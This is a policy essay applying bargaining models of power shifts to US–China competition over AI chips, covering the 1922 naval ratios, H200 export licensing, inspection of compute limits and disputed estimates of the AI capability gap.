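A rising state that hides its growth is safe only until its rival finds out. It could instead give up part of the growth openly, and Chadefaux asked why rising states don't always do so. If a jump in A's chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.7 would cause a war, A could give up enough weapons or territory that its chance rises only to 0.4. States sometimes bargain this way. The Cuban missile crisis ended with a deal over missiles that would have strengthened the Soviet Union once they were operational. In 1951 France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly so that each would notice early if the other began to rearm.

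### Dividing power as well as the prize

In Chadefaux's extended model, every offer divides a stock of resources, such as weapons, as well as the prize. A's share of that stock determines its chance of winning a war in the next period. The resources have no other use, and a larger share of the prize does not make a state stronger. All equilibria of this game are peaceful, however large the shift in power would otherwise have been (Proposition 2).

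The proof relies on the fact that A can always offer to leave the resources where they are and divide the prize according to each state's present chance of winning. In the earlier two-period example, this would give A 0.2 today and B 0.8. A's chance of winning would still be 0.2 tomorrow, so A would then offer B 0.7, which is worth 0.63 today. B gets 1.43 in total, slightly more than the 1.42 it could get from war. A gets 0.47, compared with 0.28 from war, so it has no reason to make an offer that B would reject.

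A can do slightly better by offering B only what it would get from war. It can then choose how to pay.

| Limit on A's chance of winning tomorrow | A's share today | A's share tomorrow | A's total, after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 (no limit) | War | War | 0.28 |

The more power A gives up, the more of the prize it can keep today. A stricter limit therefore does not leave A worse off overall, and any limit up to about 0.43 avoids the war.

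In this model, A's power changes only if the two states agree to move resources. This is a strong assumption because most rising states keep growing whatever agreements they sign. A state that scraps its warships can build new ones if its economy is large enough. Chadefaux accepts this, but mainly concludes that a shift in power cannot explain a war by itself, and that we also have to explain what stopped the two states from bargaining to reduce the shift.

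He suspects that such trades are more common than the record shows, because a state may hold back without signing anything. In the eighteenth century, for example, the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. The suspicion is plausible but hard to test, since a state that holds back out of caution looks much like one that cannot afford more ships.

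### Why the concessions are small

Proposition 2 keeps the prize separate from the sources of power, but territory is both a prize and a source of power. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, analysed this case in a model with no last period. In each period, one state proposes a division of territory, and the other accepts it or fights. The territory each state holds then determines its chance of winning a war in the next period.

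In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. The demanding state then takes an extra slice in every period, of size

c × (1 − d)²,

where c is the other state's cost of war and d is the discount factor. If a war would cost as much as one period's enjoyment of the whole territory, c is 1, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the slice is 0.01. If territory had no effect on power, the demanding state would take c × (1 − d), or 0.1, at once and then stop.

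The slices are small because giving up land also weakens the conceding state in every later period. Accepting puts off the war for one period, which saves the state a tenth of the war's cost, or 0.1. Counting the later weakness, giving up 0.01 of the territory loses it 0.01 × 10, which is also 0.1, so it would fight rather than give up more. The calculation is the same in each period, so a state that starts with half the territory loses all of it in about fifty periods, even though it could never have done better by fighting.

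The process stops earlier if territory has less effect on the chance of winning. Suppose two equal states start with half the territory each, and an extra 0.01 of territory adds only 0.005 to the chance of winning. The concessions then shrink and end when the demanding state holds 0.7 of the territory. If an extra 0.01 adds 0.02 instead, they continue until the other state has nothing. Fearon connects this to the older idea that some military technologies favour defence and others favour attack. How much each additional chip adds to a state's power is also one of the more important unknowns about AI chips. Repeated small trades could lead to a stable balance if each chip adds less than the one before, but they could gradually ruin one side if a small lead in computing power produces a large lead in power.

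### The naval ratios of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty is probably the clearest case of states dividing a source of power by numbers. Britain had the largest navy after the First World War, but the United States had a bigger economy and had announced that it would build a fleet "second to none". Japan was expanding its navy too. In 1922 five governments agreed on limits to the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each could have.

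| Navy | Capital ships allowed (tons) | Relative to 5 for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

The United States could have outbuilt Britain but accepted equality. To reach the limit, it destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones, by Chadefaux's count. Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage and settled for 60. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so Washington knew that Japan would accept the lower figure. In return, the United States and Britain gave up a different source of power by promising not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. This made Japan's smaller fleet more useful close to home.

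The Washington treaty's limit on capital ships lasted until the end of 1936. In the meantime the navies competed in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. A treaty signed in London in 1930 limited their number as well. Many in the Japanese army and on the political right regarded it as a betrayal, and a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi later that year. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and it attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941.

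The treaty is an encouraging precedent for limiting fleets, but less so for limiting the industry that builds them. Battleships were large and slow to build, so governments could monitor each other's compliance without inspectors. But the treaty did not restrict shipyards or steel mills, so the United States kept its industrial advantage and Japan was free to rebuild once it withdrew. It is also unclear how much the treaty contributed to peace between Britain and the United States, which might not have fought anyway.

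### When power is hard to trade

Chadefaux notes that states cannot transfer some sources of power, such as morale, training, experience and knowledge. He thinks this is a smaller problem than it seems, because they win wars only in combination with material resources. If power depends equally on material resources and knowledge, as in the formula √(material × knowledge), a state whose knowledge has doubled can return to its old level of power by giving up half its material resources.

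AI fits this formula fairly well. A laboratory cannot unlearn an algorithm, and it can copy a trained model before handing it over. But algorithms and models do nothing without chips to run them, and chips are physical objects that governments can count, divide and withhold. A limit on chips could therefore restrain AI as a whole, but it would go out of date as algorithms improved. If one side's algorithms became twice as efficient in a year, its chip allowance would have to fall by half to preserve the balance. The naval ratios needed no such adjustment, because the military value of a ton of battleship did not double between 1929 and 1930.

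Trades can also fail because a resource comes in large lumps. In the earlier example, the conceding state would give up a slice of 0.01 but no more. If the smallest possible slice were 0.02, it would fight rather than give one up. Fearon shows that the result is then a frozen border or a war, depending on whether the other state would fight to change the border. Chips are not lumpy, since a country can buy ten thousand or ten thousand and one. But power may still jump, as in Chadefaux's example of a state's first nuclear weapon. An equivalent in AI would be the smallest amount of computing power that could build a system giving its owner a decisive advantage. A state would then have reason to refuse even a small sale that brought its rival up to that amount.

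A more general problem is that most sources of power are also valuable for other reasons. Chadefaux doubts, for example, that China would slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours. AI chips are similar, because the same data centre can earn money and train military systems. Chadefaux shows that bargaining over such sources of power can break down if one state is less patient than the other.

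Suppose A holds 0.55 of a territory and would win a war with probability 0.7. Each further 0.01 of territory adds 0.04 to that probability, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. If both states have a discount factor of 0.9, A will accept 0.55 today because it can get 0.8 tomorrow. If A cares only about today, it will insist on the 0.6 it could get by fighting. Conceding this would raise A's chance of winning to 0.9 and leave B with nothing tomorrow. B would then get only 0.4 in total, so it fights, because war is worth 0.47 to it.

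Chadefaux tentatively suggests that leaders of autocracies are more patient than elected leaders. The most dangerous combination would then be a rising democracy and a declining autocracy. If that is right, a growing American lead in AI would be harder to bargain over than a growing Chinese lead. He warns that nobody can directly observe how heavily a government discounts the future, so this is at best a guess.

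Third parties create a different difficulty, because a state that gives up power to reassure one rival also becomes weaker against everyone else. In Chadefaux's example, B lies between A and C and has to make concessions to C, which is declining. Those concessions will weaken B when it next bargains with A, and if they weaken it enough, B would rather fight C. The example leaves out alliances, which might change the result. In the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI already has too many important players for a deal between Washington and Beijing to be enough, and that private companies matter as much as some states. Third countries can also weaken a limit on chips by renting out their data centres, since the user of a chip does not need to be in the same country.

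Domestic politics can undo a deal that suits both governments. The attack on Hamaguchi shows the personal risk for a leader who gives up power, and a successor may abandon the agreement. American chip policy is already unstable. An economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* attributes the latest restrictions to divisions within the Trump administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November 2026 that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict some Nvidia exports, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China has to consider whether any American offer would still hold after the officials who made it leave office.

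### What Washington and Beijing have actually traded

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, American officials had reportedly come to think that a complete ban was speeding up China's efforts to make its own chips. They thought selling the H200 while holding back newer designs might slow those efforts and still preserve the American lead.

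The formal rule followed in January 2026. It replaced a presumption that Washington would refuse export applications with a review of each case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

- Exports must not reduce the supply available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau must not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.
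- Chinese buyers must follow compliance and screening procedures.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- Chips that enter the United States on their way to China face a 25 per cent tariff.

The limit of one half is a ratio, like those of 1922, but much weaker. It covers new shipments of certain older chips, but not the newer ones that American companies can buy or the chips China makes for itself. Most importantly, Washington alone set the limit and can change it, so it does nothing to reassure Beijing about the future.

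By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, or about 750,000 in total. But Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that Nvidia had not delivered any, because the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

Some chips did arrive later. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, for the quarter ending on 25 October 2026, but did not say how much came from the H200. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, but around 600,000 more were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. On 17 November, Nvidia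 said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, without explaining why or for how long.

So the US government offered China a source of power, and the Chinese government mostly turned it down. A simple bargaining model wouldn't predict this, because in that model a state takes any power its rival is willing to hand over. The refusal makes more sense if buying the chips would weaken China later by taking customers from its own chipmakers. Suppose that buying adds 0.05 to China's share of the prize today but reduces its share by 0.01 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later losses are worth 0.09 today, which is more than the gain, so China should refuse. If the discount factor is 0.8, they are worth only 0.04, and China should buy.

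Beijing's behaviour looks like an attempt to get some of the benefit without the dependence. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Chinese regulators considered making companies buy domestic chips as a condition of importing the H200. But there are other explanations. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says Beijing was also worried about hidden vulnerabilities, and that its guidance to companies followed a change on the American side, though what changed remains unclear. Beijing may also have hoped that refusing would bring a better offer.

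While the two governments argued, the H200 went from one generation behind Nvidia's best chips in December 2025 to two generations behind by November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. This ageing makes a sale less permanent than it appears. Although the United States cannot take back chips already sold, it can withdraw the licence for the next batch.

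Suppose a chip loses a third of its usefulness each year relative to the newest ones. A country that receives one batch a year will eventually hold a stock worth three new batches. If deliveries stop, the stock is worth two batches after a year and less than one after three. A seller can therefore punish a breach fairly quickly if it delivers in yearly instalments, but not if it has already delivered everything. Even then, the buyer keeps whatever it trained or learned on the chips, which does not lose value in the same way. The threat to cut off supply also gives the buyer a reason to develop its own chips, which would eventually make the threat worthless.

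On 16 November the Trump administration extended its controls to chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Head Topics reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. This partly closes the third-country loophole. In an interview the same week, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That would repeat the H200 policy with a newer chip and keep China a fixed distance behind the most advanced chips.

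China can also withhold something the United States needs. It can restrict exports of rare earths, a group of metals that American manufacturers use, but has held off as part of a trade truce. It had also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire in late November. After the new chip rule, the Chinese Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. NDTV reported on 20 November that new controls on rare earths would wreck the truce, which runs until 10 January 2027.

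Each side can therefore punish the other without a court, which is roughly what an agreement between states requires. But these threats work only while the other side lacks a substitute, and both are looking for one. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that chips and export controls were still in dispute after the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and that another meeting is expected in Miami in December.

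### Chips for safety

In a proposed trade known as "chips for safety", the United States would ease its export controls and China would commit to stronger AI safety measures. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) says that Washington should reject any such deal, as it did in 2024. At the two governments' first official talks on AI, held in Geneva that year, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted.

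Bargaining theory gives one good reason for rejecting the trade. China would receive a source of power at once, in return for behaviour that is hard to observe and that it could abandon later. Delivering the chips in instalments would reduce this problem, because Washington could stop deliveries if it had evidence of a breach. But that evidence would be difficult to get, because it is much harder to check how carefully a laboratory tests its models than to count chips.

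A separate reason is that China may want some of these measures anyway. Singer points out that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and a co-founder of Anthropic, the American AI company, said the results were similar to his company's. If China does want them, Washington would be making concessions for measures that China would take without them. But a government can care about a risk and still spend less on it than its rival would like.

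Singer prefers narrow talks about how to test models for extreme risks. Each side could explain how it organises the teams that try to make a model misbehave, without revealing the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data or the specialist biology it feeds into its models. This exchange moves little power between them, so it avoids the commitment problem. But it does nothing to slow the shift in power that might cause a conflict.

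### Checking a limit on computing power

If the two governments did agree to limit their chips, each would want to check that the other was complying, and those checks could shift power. In 2020, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman made this argument about arms control in general. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a state is keeping a limit may also see where its forces are and how to defeat them. Coe and Vaynman's main case is Iraq, which obstructed weapons inspectors partly because it feared that what they learned would help an attacker.

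A deal is possible only if each state would save more in arms spending than inspections would make it lose in later bargaining. If a limit would save each state 0.1 of the prize in arms spending, but inspections would make one of them lose 0.15 in later bargaining, that state will refuse. It will agree if less intrusive inspections cut this loss to 0.05, provided they can still detect cheating.

The H200 sales have already produced a small version of this problem. The chips have to pass through American territory, where a laboratory checks their performance and security. The inspection reassures Washington about what it is selling, but it also gives Beijing a reason to suspect tampering.

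Vaynman and Volpe think that AI is harder to inspect than almost any earlier technology. They place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look the same and both are spread throughout the economy. Nuclear technology is easier to inspect because it is confined to a small part of the economy, so an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's conventional forces. To confirm what an AI model is for, an inspector might have to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it, which would expose commercial and military secrets.

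This argument is strongest for limits on models or on military uses. A limit on the number of chips would require less access, since an inspector could count the chips in a building without reading any code. But a full count would show a rival where the large data centres are, which would help anyone planning an attack. It would also miss hidden sites and would not show what the chips were used for. Governments' promises about how they will use AI raise harder problems.

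Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject agreed limits on AI altogether. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would have its own side ignore it. China is also behind in some areas, so it would gain if others slowed down while it continued in secret. Instead, they want the United States and its allies to deny China the inputs to AI. Part of their historical evidence, Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, does not show the danger of secret cheating, because, as they acknowledge, the other governments knew about the violations and chose not to act. Better inspection would not have helped. Denying inputs can also give a rival a reason to attack instead of waiting, as American restrictions gave Japan in 1941.

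Vaynman and Volpe are nearly as pessimistic about limiting AI itself, but they think governments could make its military uses easier to see. They cite the precedent of long-range missiles and space launchers, which the United States and the Soviet Union deployed in much the same way in the 1960s. By the 1970s, for reasons other than arms control, both governments had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos and kept the launchers above ground, so an observer could tell them apart.

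They propose that a small group of leading states and companies do something similar on purpose, as an "AI cartel". Members would build military AI on separate hardware or isolated networks, give it a digital watermark, and make its decisions auditable. They would share advanced military AI only with countries that did the same. The cartel would be modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members kept sensitive technology from India until 2008. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing access to large markets.

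The cartel would not limit anyone's computing power, though it might make later limits easier to agree on. But a state with something to hide could leave the watermark off a system, and finding that system would again require the intrusive inspections that put AI in the dead zone. The cartel also would not cover any advantage from civilian AI, such as faster economic growth.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the scheme depends on fairly demanding conditions: a state can't keep a secret lead for long, the lead isn't worth much while it lasts, and being first to AGI doesn't allow a state to eliminate its rivals. Under the same conditions, AI would shift power too little or too slowly to cause a war. If the conditions don't hold, a limit would be more valuable, but each side would have more to gain by cheating.

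## Disagreement over whether the US lead in AI will grow

Before two states can bargain over chips, each must estimate how strong it will be without a deal. In 2026, measurements of the US lead over China in AI ranged from almost nothing to eight months. Forecasts of the future lead differ even more.

### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. They used an index that their employer, the research institute Epoch AI, builds from many tests. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, while the leading American companies keep their best models closed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has a newer figure for hacking skills alone.

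Two governments also run tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on tasks from hacking to mathematics. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. Stanford University's AI Index more simply compares the scores of each country's top model, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026).

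| Date | Who measured | What they compared with the American frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| March 2026 | Stanford, in Business Today | China's top model | 2.7% |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | Best open models since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Best open models, hacking only | 4–7 months |
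| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open model, hacking only | 6–7 months |

CAISI explains its method in most detail. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models to give each one a score. DeepSeek V4 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 460 points higher. On CAISI's scale, that means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than ten times DeepSeek V4's.

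DeepSeek's own results put the same model only about two months behind. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |
| Software engineering (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 46% |

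Both models score near the maximum on the first two tests, so these tests cannot show much of a gap. The other three leave more room, but DeepSeek did not report results on them. CAISI had fixed its list in advance, so it did not choose tests because DeepSeek did badly on them. *How far behind are open models?* supports CAISI's higher figure, since it finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also warns that testers can make the gap look larger than it is, because they often rent Chinese models from third parties, who may run them badly. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 itself and reproduced one of the company's own results to check its setup.

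The 2.7 per cent gap in scores that Stanford reported is the least informative of these figures, because models with similar scores can differ greatly on hard tasks. Stanford also reported that American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, but on Epoch's index every leading model since 2023 has been American.

Analysts can also disagree about how to convert scores into months. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a leading model is unlikely to have exactly the same score as the follower. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, lists three ways to measure the gap. An analyst can count from the nearest leading model above the follower's score, count from the nearest one below it, or, as scaling01 prefers, draw smooth lines through both sets of results and measure the distance between them.

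It matters a lot whether the lead is measured in months or in points. Epoch AI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, a score of 149.9, about the same as the 150.0 of GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. Two weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months before. The 1.7-point difference between the two Chinese models is well within the margin of error, but it cut the lag by three months. The lead also looks larger in points than in months. Open models were 8 points behind on average, which is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to cover it.

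These figures don't show conclusively whether the lead is growing. Epoch's estimate of the overall lag for open models rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In hacking, UK AISI found that the lag was shorter than the 6–10 months it had been for most of 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on 70 short tasks, but on a simulated attack on a company network it matched only a model that was nearly seven months old. UK AISI warned that these results did not show whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

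Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, repeated part of that jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models did so six or seven times. In 41 tasks that involved writing code to exploit a browser flaw, it never took full control of the target, whereas the best American models did so in 20 on average. Epoch's October figure of 6–7 months is at the top of UK AISI's July range, but the two used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap grew.

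### How much compute each country has

The gap in compute is much larger than the gap in models.

| What the figure counts | United States | China | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of AI chip clusters | 75% of the world total | 15% | May 2025 |
| AI compute that has ended up in each country since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | October 2026 |
| AI compute owned by five American companies | 71% | – | End of 2025 |

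The first row comes from Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, the second from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and the third from a separate count of chip owners by Epoch AI. The figures differ partly because a company can own chips outside its home country. A count of clusters also depends on which ones outsiders can find. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as a lower bound, because it counts only verified systems and data on China's computing infrastructure are opaque.

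Smuggling makes China's total compute even harder to estimate. Epoch's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If Epoch is right about the compute that wasn't smuggled, China had between 1.6 million and 2.9 million H100-equivalents in total.

New production favours the United States even more. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also weaker, so its output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia. In one year, Nvidia will therefore ship about ten times as much compute as China had at the end of 2025. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy towards China in the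 Biden White House, puts China's production even lower in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, at about 2 per cent of the computing power of American firms. He also says that China is eight months behind, but he does not explain how he got this figure, so it may not be independent of CAISI's.

China has had roughly a seventh as much compute as the US, yet its models have been only about seven months behind on average. Forecasters disagree largely because they interpret this differently. Some conclude that compute matters less than people think, while others expect the shortage to hurt China more once its chip stockpiles run out.

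### Why the lead might grow

If computing power determines who leads in AI, the US lead should grow. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to a chip's processor. It has relied heavily on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch assumes the stockpile will run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent. After that, the chips' own weakness becomes the bigger problem. US controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

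The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimates, in which a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's entire 2026 production. But neither expects Huawei to catch up this decade.

The forecast also depends on US policy. McGuire thinks that much tighter export controls could extend the lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He also says that models double in capability every four months. At that pace, an eight-month lead would make US models 4 times as capable as China's, an eighteen-month lead about 23 times, and a two-year lead 64 times. He doesn't show how he arrived at eighteen or twenty-four months, so this is better read as an informed guess than as an estimate. The controls could also loosen. According to the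 Council on Foreign Relations article, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

AI could also widen the gap by speeding up AI research. Segal argues that the leading countries may pull further ahead if companies can use advanced models to build better ones. He is writing about smaller powers trying to catch up with the United States and China, but the argument also applies to China if it stays behind.

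Suppose the newest models double the speed of research, and the follower gets equivalent models eight months after the leader. During those eight months, the leader makes as much progress as used to take sixteen months, while the follower makes only eight months' worth. The gap in capability doubles, from eight months of progress at the old pace to sixteen. The follower then speeds up too, and still reaches each new level eight months after the leader. An analyst who measures the gap in capability could therefore correctly report that it had doubled, while one who measures it in time could correctly report that it had not changed.

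### Why the lead might shrink

In Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive claims that Chinese chip firms have largely overcome the US restrictions and that Chinese models rival American ones. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports more modestly that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a bolder claim by the delivery company Meituan, which says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips.

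Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* agrees that the specifications of Chinese hardware are catching up, but describes the software for that hardware as unstable and poorly documented. Chinese developers will therefore probably keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

Another way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. McGuire accuses China of doing this to American models on a large scale. Distillation could explain how China stays close with so little compute, but it is a poor way to overtake the US because it requires a stronger model to copy.

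China could also get more out of each chip. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. UK AISI estimated that a full run of the simulated network attack costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5. These comparisons rest on listed prices, which may not reflect what a model costs to run. American companies can also study open Chinese models and adopt whatever makes them efficient.

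Energy matters in the longer term. In a comment on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, one forecaster gives China a "very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030. By then, China might have mastered the most advanced chipmaking machines, and American data centres might be short of power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects a smaller change, with China's share of world compute rising from about 11 per cent to 15 per cent by 2031.

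Open models could make a lead less valuable even if they never catch up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic most of its growth (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026). If a cheap model is good enough, customers may not pay for the best one. So far many still do, judging by Epoch's estimate that China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

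In its 2017 national AI plan, the Chinese government set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A goal is not a forecast, but McGuire believes that Beijing does expect to catch up. Some Chinese developers are less confident. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Tang Jie of Z.ai said that the gap might be widening. Justin Lin of Alibaba estimated at most a 20 per cent chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years.

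Public statements may also not reflect what people believe. Huawei sells chips, so it benefits if customers think the controls have failed. Chinese officials want the controls lifted, and McGuire reports that these officials and Chinese AI companies repeatedly call the controls the biggest constraint on the country's AI.

### How the disagreement blocks a deal

Suppose Washington expects its share of the prize to rise from 0.5 to 0.8, while Beijing expects that share to stay at 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, Washington will sign a permanent settlement only if it gets at least 0.77, but Beijing will offer at most 0.5. In the earlier example of a rising state, both states expected the rise, so both would accept 0.77 and the difficulty was enforcing it. Here they couldn't agree even if a court could enforce any deal they signed.

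They will wait unless they lose more than this difference of 0.27 by not settling. If the loss were permanent, it would have to exceed 0.27 of the prize per period for the two states combined. If they would learn in the next period which of them was right, the loss in the meantime would have to be ten times as large, or 2.7 times the prize for that period. Lost trade and extra arms could hardly amount to that much. A war might, but a state that expects no shift in power has no reason for a preventive attack. The disagreement therefore removes much of the pressure on Washington to settle.

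The same thing happens if both states expect to gain. If each thinks its own share will rise from 0.5 to 0.7, each wants at least 0.68 today. Their demands add up to 1.36, 0.36 more than there is to divide. This case may be closer to the real situation, at least if McGuire is right about what Beijing expects.

If each state instead feared that the other would gain, they would settle easily. A state that expected its share to fall to 0.3 would accept 0.32 today, so if both expected this, both would accept any split that gave each at least 0.32. Similarly, an American official who worries that China is catching up and a Chinese engineer who worries that China is falling behind could agree quite quickly. Disagreement therefore blocks a deal only when both sides are too optimistic.

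The two governments could also sign a treaty that gave a 0.7 share to whichever country was ahead in three years. Both would be willing to sign if each expected to be ahead. But they would first have to agree on how to measure the lead, and DeepSeek V4 was either two or eight months behind depending on who chose the tests.

### Waiting for the other side to come round

The economist Muhamet Yildiz showed why mutual optimism does not always cause delay in *Bargaining without a Common Prior* (2003). In his model, the two sides hold different beliefs about their future bargaining power, and each knows what the other believes.

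Suppose two sides are dividing a prize worth 1 today, which loses a tenth of its value with every round of delay, and chance determines who makes the offer in each round. Each side thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of making the next offer. If the next round is the last, whoever makes the offer can take everything, so each side values waiting at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Together they want 1.62, which is more than the prize is worth, so they can't agree today.

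Now suppose there is no last round. Whoever makes the next offer will face a rival that is still optimistic and will refuse anything less than about 0.47. Making the offer is then worth much less, because it can bring at most 0.53. Each side values waiting at only about 0.47, and they agree at once because these values add up to 0.94, which is less than the whole. If both sides will stay optimistic whatever happens, neither can gain by waiting for the other to give in.

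In *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), Yildiz models two sides that learn as they bargain. Each expects the evidence to prove it right and lead the other to lower its demands, so both wait. Both could have worked out at the start when they would settle. If they learn very slowly, they agree immediately, but if they are patient enough, the delay can be very long.

Whether the US and China settle also depends on how soon they will learn whose forecast is right. Suppose they lose a combined 0.1 in every period without a settlement, and after some number of periods the American share will either jump to 0.8 or prove to be stuck at 0.5. They wait if that moment is 13 periods away or less. If it is further away, they settle now, because they would lose more by waiting than they expect to gain from being proved right. Governments that expect AI to transform research within a few years therefore have more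 reason to wait than governments that expect slow progress.

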